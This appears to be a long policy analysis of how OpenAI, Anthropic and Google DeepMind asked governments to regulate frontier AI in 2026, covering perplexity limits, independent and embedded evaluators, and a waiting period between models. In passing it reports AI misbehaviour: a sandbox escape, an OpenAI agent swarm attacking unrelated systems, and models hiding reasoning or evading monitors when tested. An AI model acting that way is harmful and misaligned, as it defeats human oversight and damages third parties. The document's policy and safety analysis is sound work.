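The entries on the right determine how strict the law would be, and OpenAI wants CAISI to work out some of them with the labs. Khan considers industry's role in defining the measurements a more lasting source of leverage than the statute itself, because whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement defines what counts as dangerous. The labs hold most of the expertise, so CAISI would struggle to do this work without them, but it could still publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say. Khan also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to assess, the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to create a private industry to do so.

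### From an international authority to a coordinator

A week after the blueprint, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* and other news reports said that OpenAI wanted a global body to oversee AI. They were based on a June 8 post by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, which is mostly about the company's plans and has one short paragraph on the subject. Altman and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had long believed the world would eventually need an international organization to coordinate the main AI projects and make a catastrophe less likely. They said one of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defenses could keep pace.

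The press's word "watchdog" fits OpenAI's 2023 proposal better than this one. The June post does not mention inspections, audits, compliance tests or limits on deployment, all of which OpenAI wanted in 2023. It does make slowing development an explicit purpose of the organization. But if labs agreed to slow down, a coordinator without inspectors would have to rely on their word, or on whatever national governments chose to share, to check that they had.

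In May 2026, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a US-led body with China as a member, and he compared it to the IAEA (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposes that national AI safety institutes develop shared tests. In time, their network could help governments judge whether agreed safeguards were in use, which is the closest the blueprint comes to international inspection.

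In the *Financial Times* in July, Altman proposed a US-led international forum. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that it would include government representatives and independent technical experts, set standards, and analyze capabilities and risks. It would also make AI technology available to participating countries and companies that followed the rules. Offering this access would give the forum some leverage, like the IAEA's over states that want its help with a reactor. But access would be worth little to a lab that already has the best models, so the forum would put more pressure on countries that lack frontier AI than on OpenAI.

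By September OpenAI was asking more for international standards than for an international authority. Lehane wanted governments to agree on how to measure capabilities and on "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. Standards are easier to achieve than the authority proposed in 2023, because each government would keep control of its own companies. For the same reason, a government that did not want to slow its own labs could decline to apply them.

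### Limits relative to people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026 and signed by Altman and Brockman, gives the company's fullest position on the end stage. Altman and Brockman addressed other labs at least as much as governments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quoted them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They wanted every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

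They proposed two principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). These limits could loosen as safety and security techniques improve and as people become more capable. The second is that a lab should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each new capability threshold.

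The argument for a limit applies even to an AI with the right goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post as warning that a perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". People could not check its advice or tell a good decision from a bad one. Better alignment alone would not solve this, so OpenAI ties the limit to the gap between AI and people. Like the yearly cap of 2023, such a limit would need much of the surveillance that OpenAI had cited as a reason not to ban superintelligence.

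The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start because almost every other safeguard relies on it. Developers now monitor agents partly by reading the reasoning that models write as they work. Lehane reported in September that OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model this way throughout its tasks. A lab would fail the test if a more capable model's written reasoning stopped reflecting how it reached its decisions, or if the model did too much work too quickly for anyone to review. One could test the monitoring by secretly instructing a model to misbehave in a few thousand trial tasks and counting how many cases the monitors catch. But a pass would require an agreed catch rate, and a model that recognized the trials might behave differently in them.

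Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to labs that did not. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes called the whole thing "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

He is right about the current text, since no lab could break a limit that nobody has set. But a limit can still bind labs if it changes over time. Train drivers have to obey speed limits, even though those limits rise when engineers improve the track. Whether a changing limit binds OpenAI depends on who decides that its safeguards have improved. If OpenAI assessed its own safeguards and then raised its own limit, the rule would allow whatever OpenAI had decided to build.

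OpenAI says in the post that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after the sandbox escape, at "a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that it would accept a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI uses the pause to argue for shared rules, because a cautious lab that stops alone falls behind. That argument is sound, and it also supports involving governments, because rivals have a motive to cheat on an agreement if nobody checks compliance or punishes violations.

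### Perplexity as a speedometer

Any limit on capability needs a unit of measurement, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal for a yearly cap didn't have one. Pachocki (2026) proposed one on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. A measure of how well the model predicts should therefore track the underlying progress.

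Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that came next in text it did not see during training. For example, a model might give the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1.

1. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability: 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30.
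2. Average them. The total is 4.61, so the average is 1.15. This is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss.
3. Raise *e* to that power. *e*^1.15 is about 3.2, which is the perplexity.

On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, its log-perplexity would be 0.63 and its perplexity 1.9. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

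OpenAI measured its models on a dataset of its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
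|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small differences per token compound. The gap between 0.99 and 0.76 is 0.23 per token, so over 1,000 tokens the better model gives the correct text about 10¹⁰⁰ times as much probability as GPT-3.5 does. A treaty based on this measure would have to be precise to the second decimal place. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

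Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, who made this point and thought perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", but was not sure it was the right measure. A perplexity limit could also be applied during training, whereas capability tests come after much of the training is over. Labs track the loss during training and can often forecast its final value from smaller runs, so an inspector could ask for the forecast in advance and stop the run if it reached the limit.

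But perplexity doesn't reflect many gains in capability. OpenAI itself notes that step-by-step reasoning, which has made models far more capable, does not lower it. A lab could stay at the perplexity limit and still improve its model through more training on reasoning, better tools or larger teams of agents. The limit would slow one source of progress and push effort toward the others, which may be harder to monitor.

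OpenAI wants to limit how far models exceed human ability, which perplexity also measures poorly. People are worse at guessing the next token than some fairly small language models from several years ago, which were plainly not superintelligent. Perplexity can rank models, but somebody would have to use other tests to decide which value corresponds to ability too far above human level.

Comparing labs is also difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score per token. They would need a common unit, such as a score per byte, and a common test set. OpenAI's private code can't serve as that set because competitors have no access to it and its style may favor OpenAI's own models. A public test set would leak into training data and make every model look better than it is. The obvious solution is for an outside inspector to keep the test set secret and run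 it on each lab's models, but OpenAI has not named one. Publishing the scores was still useful, although it told competitors how far OpenAI had got.

### When would the stricter rules begin?

For today's models, OpenAI wants a federal law that requires the largest labs to test, disclose and report, but lets them decide whether to release their models. For superintelligence, it wants capability limits, proof of safeguards and the ability to slow or stop development everywhere. Its proposals for today's models are nearly as detailed as legislation, while those for superintelligence are mostly principles.

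OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI measure progress toward recursive self-improvement and tell policymakers when further safeguards might be needed. OpenAI also wants the center to be able to take on new responsibilities over time. But a measurement would not trigger any action by itself. If CAISI reported that AI systems were doing most of a lab's research, Congress would still have to pass another law before anyone could use the report to make the lab slow down, unless officials stretched an existing power, as they did in June.

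Congress could deal with this by writing the trigger into the first law. CAISI might begin with the advisory role that OpenAI proposes and automatically gain blocking power once a lab's models passed a stated level, or once the lab could no longer show that it could monitor them. This would be consistent with nearly everything OpenAI has said about superintelligence, and today's models would not need the prior approval that Altman called disastrous. Congress would have to act soon, because OpenAI expects AI systems to be doing a significant part of its research by March 2028, and Pachocki thinks another rush of advances in basic training is conceivable as early as 2027.

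## What does Anthropic ask governments to do?

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic asked Congress for a law that would require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay the release of those that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz reported. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had proposed a federal law that would leave every release decision with the developer. A year before its own request, Anthropic had asked only for disclosure. By the end of November 2026, it also wanted officials to be able to stop a training run.

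| Date | What Anthropic wanted the law to do |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Make the largest developers publish their safety practices |
| June 2026 | Require outside evaluation, and let the government block or deter a release |
| September 2026 | Require embedded evaluators, and help labs in democracies slow down together |
| October 2026 (leaked draft bill) | Let a court block a model that poses an imminent risk |
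| November 2026 | Let the government block training too, and make labs wait before using a new model to build the next |

The requests mostly grow stronger, but the October draft is weaker than what Anthropic had published in June.

### Disclosure, and why it stopped being enough

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that each of the largest developers write a "secure development framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or act dangerously on their own. The company would publish the framework, certify that it was complying, and release a system card (a summary of tests and results) with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic suggested covering companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with annual research or capital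 spending of around $1 billion. It warned against rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

Anthropic acknowledged that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had frameworks of this kind, so the law would mostly have required what they already did. The one new constraint would have been that a lab could not stop disclosing if it later found disclosure inconvenient.

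Amodei defends that modest request as right for its time. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could foresee that AI might help make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, he argues that a fixed list of requirements can easily put 95 percent of the compliance work into items that hardly matter while leaving out the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy when that happens, but Congress would find it much harder to rewrite a statute.

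Amodei changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic reported had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and risks from AI acting autonomously not long after. Disclosure would let the public know that such a model was coming, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to stop it.

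Waiting until a dangerous model exists to ask for blocking power is risky. The risk may be tolerable for cyberattacks, because a lab can hold a model back while software companies fix the flaws it finds. Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. If a government waits for the same kind of proof about biology or loss of control, that proof could come from a catastrophe.

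### Who and what the June framework covers

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover only developers that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, low enough that 10,000 chips would pass it in about 29 days if each did 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of an inspected data center. So the financial test is what exempts smaller companies. A startup that earned $50 million and spent $300 million on research would be exempt even if its model could help design a pathogen. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may make sense later, and it wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

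Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. The fourth risk is relevant to the end stage because a model that speeds up AI research can help create models with dangerous abilities, even if it lacks those abilities itself.

Every six months a developer would publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including any it used only in-house that were substantially riskier than those it sold. It would report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days. OpenAI left that term for others to define, but Anthropic's definition includes the theft of a model's weights. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

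Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models, and publish a review of whether the developer's conclusions are sound and its redactions justified. Reviewing the redactions would close the gap that Khan found in OpenAI's blueprint.

A lab could still look for a lenient evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random, and that a common industry fund pay them. These would be good rules, because without them a lab would choose its own evaluator from the very few available. But Anthropic offers them only as possibilities, while it firmly recommends requiring labs to hire an evaluator.

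### How the government could block a model

Anthropic is less definite about blocking power and sets out a menu of options. In its main version, an agency would read the company's reports and the evaluator's review and look for one of four violations:

1. The company did not complete or publish the documents.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
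4. The company or the evaluator found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court to impose any of these measures, and forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk.

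An evaluator could pass a model that government scientists later discover can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Under that second safeguard, the agency could not block the model because of their discovery. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or wait for the company or the evaluator to reach the same conclusion.

Such an agency would be weaker than the FAA, which Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble. Developers could release a model without prior approval, and the agency would have to find a violation to stop them. But Anthropic says a government body could eventually take over the evaluations, which would bring the system closer to the one Amodei describes.

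In the second half of the framework, Anthropic asks governments to prepare for attacks that get through anyway. It wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments to stockpile respirators. It also wants national cybersecurity agencies to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws as they do now, each in under seven days. Anthropic gives governments the least guidance on loss of control, the risk that most distinguishes superintelligence from earlier technology. It offers little beyond a call for more research and for ways to detect and shut down AI systems that have escaped their developers.

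### Limits on governments, and a coalition of democracies

Anthropic also wants the law to restrain the government. The government put the company on a national security blacklist for refusing to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and giving courts or a legal panel an "off switch" for those used abroad. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, which helps explain why he asks for blocking power but attaches so many protections to it.

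Internationally, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would make their safety rules compatible, defend each other against attacks that use AI, and refuse to use AI for repression. The coalition would gradually admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no inspectors and no power over labs. It would resemble the IAEA less than anything OpenAI proposed in 2023. It would use the chip supply to put pressure on countries outside the coalition. Any constraint on Anthropic would still have to come from US law.

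### The leaked draft bill

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft was weaker than the framework in several places.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend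 one.

In June Anthropic had mentioned imminence only as a reason for courts to act faster, but the draft made it a condition for acting at all. This condition would be hard to meet in the end stage, when a lab's model might be doing most of the work on a much more capable successor but nobody could show that 50 people were about to die.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, identifies two more weaknesses. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. The court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER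 Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, but better on security and on automated research.

After the June directive, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. Under the draft, officials would have had to make their case in public and prove it. But a court can still protect a company from arbitrary orders if the law sets a lower threshold for danger and has an agency set standards. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

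### Three steps toward a slower pace

The June proposals dealt with dangerous models one at a time. In September Amodei concluded that the speed of progress was itself a danger, for two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face's. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

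Amodei still thinks the pause that people called for in 2023 made little sense at the time. The models of that time could not deceive anyone in a sophisticated way or act coherently in the world, so studying their misbehavior was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can now learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks even an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

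He proposed three steps. First, frontier labs would admit embedded evaluators. Second, labs in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would support this, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other labs.

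The later steps depend on the evaluators. An outsider who tests only finished models can't tell whether a lab has slowed down, because the evidence is in its research logs, training plans and staff conversations. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). As a precedent, he cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

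Anthropic, however, invited its evaluators and, without a law, could end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said both companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. A statute could answer that criticism by letting an agency appoint the evaluators and requiring them to report to the agency even when the lab objects.

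### Five principles for a federal law

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

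*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the principles at length. Companies would have to assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, through a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

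Of the three documents, only Amodei's November outline would let a government stop a lab from training a model that the lab never planned to sell. The June framework dealt mainly with models already in use, and OpenAI's blueprint would let officials learn about a lab's internal models but not act on them.

That power would be difficult to use well. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, supports it but expects contested judgment calls because no one can measure these risks well. A company could fairly complain that an official had stopped a billion-dollar training run on a hunch. Amodei's process might make the official write down and defend the hunch, but officials would still lack the science to measure the risks.

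### The waiting period between models

The speed limit is Amodei's most specific idea. He points out that recursive self-improvement ranges from using AI to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, which labs have done for years, to a model building its successor, which then builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks the latter may soon be possible and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it.

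To separate the two, he would bar a lab from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Meanwhile, the lab could continue research with its older models.

A simplified example shows how much time this would gain. Suppose a lab needs 100 days to develop a model with the AI it has now, and each new model makes its research 25 percent faster. With no waiting period, the second model takes 80 days, the third 64 and the fourth 51. If the lab has to wait 60 days before using each new model, it works at the old speed for the first 60 days of each project and at the new speed after that.

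| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 80 days | 83 days | 92 days |
| Third | 64 days | 67 days | 76 days |
| Fourth | 51 days | 54 days | 63 days |
| Total | 195 days | 204 days | 231 days |

A 60-day wait adds only 12 days per model, because the lab keeps working during the wait at its old speed, which is a fifth slower than the new one. The delay would be longer if each model brought a bigger increase in speed. As projects get shorter, the 12 days also become a larger share of each one, rising from 13 percent for the second model to 19 percent for the fourth. So the rule would slow a lab most when its progress was fastest, which fits Amodei's comparison with the control rods of a nuclear reactor.

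The delay is also modest in more detailed estimates. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. But both fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

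Lifland's figures also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which would need a definition. If a lab made ten updates that each improved a model by 3 percent, each might be too small to count as significant, but together they would make the model 34 percent better. An agency could prevent labs from avoiding the wait this way by comparing each new model with the last one that completed it.

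The waiting period may be more useful for the inspection it allows than for the delay itself. Evaluators would have two or three months with a new model before it could influence its successors. If they found that it was hiding its reasoning or sabotaging its monitoring, the agency could extend the wait before the model had written any of the next one's training code. By September, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), so such a flaw would have many opportunities to spread to later models.

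### What Anthropic has done without a law

Amodei says Anthropic's own 14-day wait may grow longer. The company has delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next generation of models, by six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic is using the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers.

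Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the pre-training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right. A six-week delay can erase a good part of a company's lead but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, because the company's other research continues and its rivals don't stop. Moving the staff may do more good, since they will no longer be working to make models more capable.

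### Preemption and liability

In June Anthropic said Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework. Even then, it said, preemption should cover only the specific functions the federal law takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and courts should resolve any doubt in favor of the states. The October draft would have overridden California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois and replaced them with the weaker scheme described above. It was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

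By November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This differs from the draft and from OpenAI's position that a federal framework should override state laws on the same risks. The word "most" is open to interpretation, and Anthropic's revised bill will be better evidence of what it means.

Amodei is firmer on liability. He argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that a company that fails to take reasonable care should pay for its share of the harm. Under his approach, if a model passed every federal test and criminals then used it to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient's family could still sue, arguing that the developer had ignored warnings about that kind of attack. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes much else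 in Amodei's essay but strongly agrees with him on both preemption and liability.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's requests are based on a theory about how one company can make the others safer, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

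This probably works best for practices that companies can copy with little sacrifice. A rival loses nothing by publishing a system card to recruit better researchers. But if it waits 90 days before using its best model and its competitors don't, it may lose its place at the frontier, and few recruits would make up for that. So it makes sense that Anthropic relied on example for disclosure but turned to the law as its proposals became more burdensome. The law would also apply to companies that don't care what job candidates think.

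Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to pursue a "race to the top" on safety, and that it draws its competitors into both races. He considers even the best current safety practice woefully inadequate, so he thinks raising every company to that level doesn't justify making superintelligence arrive sooner. A company could also set an example on safety while in second place.

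Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not leading. But he thinks a leader has more influence, and he denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic has at times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and he believes its record supports the strategy overall. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

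There is no way to know how the past six years would have gone without Anthropic, so its record can't settle the dispute. But Amodei's proposals weaken his case for keeping Anthropic in the lead. A law requiring every lab to admit evaluators and observe the waiting period would bind rivals no matter who had the best model. Anthropic would then lose much less of its influence on safety by falling to second place. It would still have some reasons to lead, such as studying the newest models first and being heard in Washington. The October draft makes the second reason less persuasive, because Anthropic used its access there to circulate a weaker bill than the one already before Congress.

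### Why slow down but not stop?

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building powerful AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely.

The first argument limits how much pacing he can ask for. In June he compared a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If only democracies slowed down, their rivals would catch up, so the slowdown could last only about as long as the democracies' lead. He therefore combines pacing with export controls, which he hopes will hold China back, and asks Congress to pass three further bills on chips and chipmaking equipment (MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security).

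Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he has spoken of gaining a year or two. Lifland expects it will take many years of slowdown to learn how to make superintelligence safe with high confidence. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he concludes that it needs an international agreement. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

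If a year or two is enough, Amodei's domestic law could gain much of that time, but only if the agency made the waits far longer than 90 days. If it takes a decade, none of his five principles would gain enough time unless other countries adopted them too. Nobody can reliably predict how long it will take, which is a good reason to start negotiating with other countries without waiting to find out.

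### Should AI ever govern?

Five days before Amodei published his five principles, a debate broke out over where he thinks AI development should lead and whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some people inside Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some of society's decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned against handing over control.

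Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never trade away self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes AI that governs people, but said more autonomy is often desirable, and could save many lives, when AI carries out a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic had gone public the week before, so he was also speaking to new shareholders.

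The distinction between performing a task and governing is clear for a self-driving car but much less clear inside a government. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to prepare 10,000 rulings a day, and an official approves each one with a click. Formally, the official governs and the AI performs a task, but in practice the AI decides who gets the money, and no voter chose to give it that power. None of Amodei's five principles would prevent this, because they regulate how labs build and release models and don't limit what governments delegate to AI.

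OpenAI's own proposal, published on the same day as *Part 2*, called for a limit on how far AI may exceed people. Amodei's waiting period limits only how fast a lab reaches that level. A lab that observed every wait and passed every evaluation could still have a model whose advice no official could check, only some months later than otherwise.

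## What does Google DeepMind ask governments to do?

Hassabis has long hoped that the world's best researchers, rather than a single company, would take the last steps to AGI together in an international laboratory like CERN. He also wanted a body like the IAEA to monitor everyone else. In July 2026 he made a more modest request, asking the US government for an American standards body, funded mostly by the AI industry, that would test frontier models before release.

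These are Hassabis's proposals more than Google's. He was DeepMind's chief executive when he spoke about a pause in January 2026 and when he signed the July proposal, but he became its chair on August 5. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as formalizing his move from daily management toward AGI strategy. He can still influence Google's thinking about AGI, but he no longer runs the work he wants governments to oversee. His successor, Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

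### A laboratory and an inspectorate

In October 2023, about a week before the first international AI safety summit, Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world should start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change. Later, he said, governments could add a research body like CERN for AI safety, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI projects. By early 2025 he wanted the CERN-like body to work on AGI, with an inspectorate alongside to watch for unsafe projects.

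He described the laboratory again at Davos in January 2026. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes him saying he had always dreamed that researchers would collaborate as AGI came close, with philosophers, social scientists and economists joining the technologists to work out what people want from the technology.

The laboratory would depend on the inspectorate to check that AI companies had stopped competing with it. CERN has no commercial rivals because nobody can sell its discoveries, but an AGI laboratory would have rivals that expected to make fortunes from the same technology. It would end the race only if governments stopped them from carrying on outside it. The companies would also have to hand over their best researchers, chips and unreleased models, and Hassabis has said little about what would persuade them to.

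### Four international institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) studies what international bodies could do about advanced AI. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and most of the others were at universities. The paper appeared in July, two months after OpenAI's post on superintelligence. It isn't DeepMind's official policy, and it doesn't claim that its four models are the most promising way to divide the work.

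| Institution | Purpose | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on AI's opportunities and risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, possibly monitor compliance | The IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Slow standard-setting, and states' reluctance to join |
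| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Do technical safety research on a large scale | CERN and the fusion project ITER | Getting access to models, and drawing safety researchers away from labs |

The commission would be useful because it would give governments a shared account of the danger before they negotiated, though it would have no power over a lab. Such an account is harder to produce for AI than for the climate. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and in 2023 there was no comparable body of research on advanced AI.

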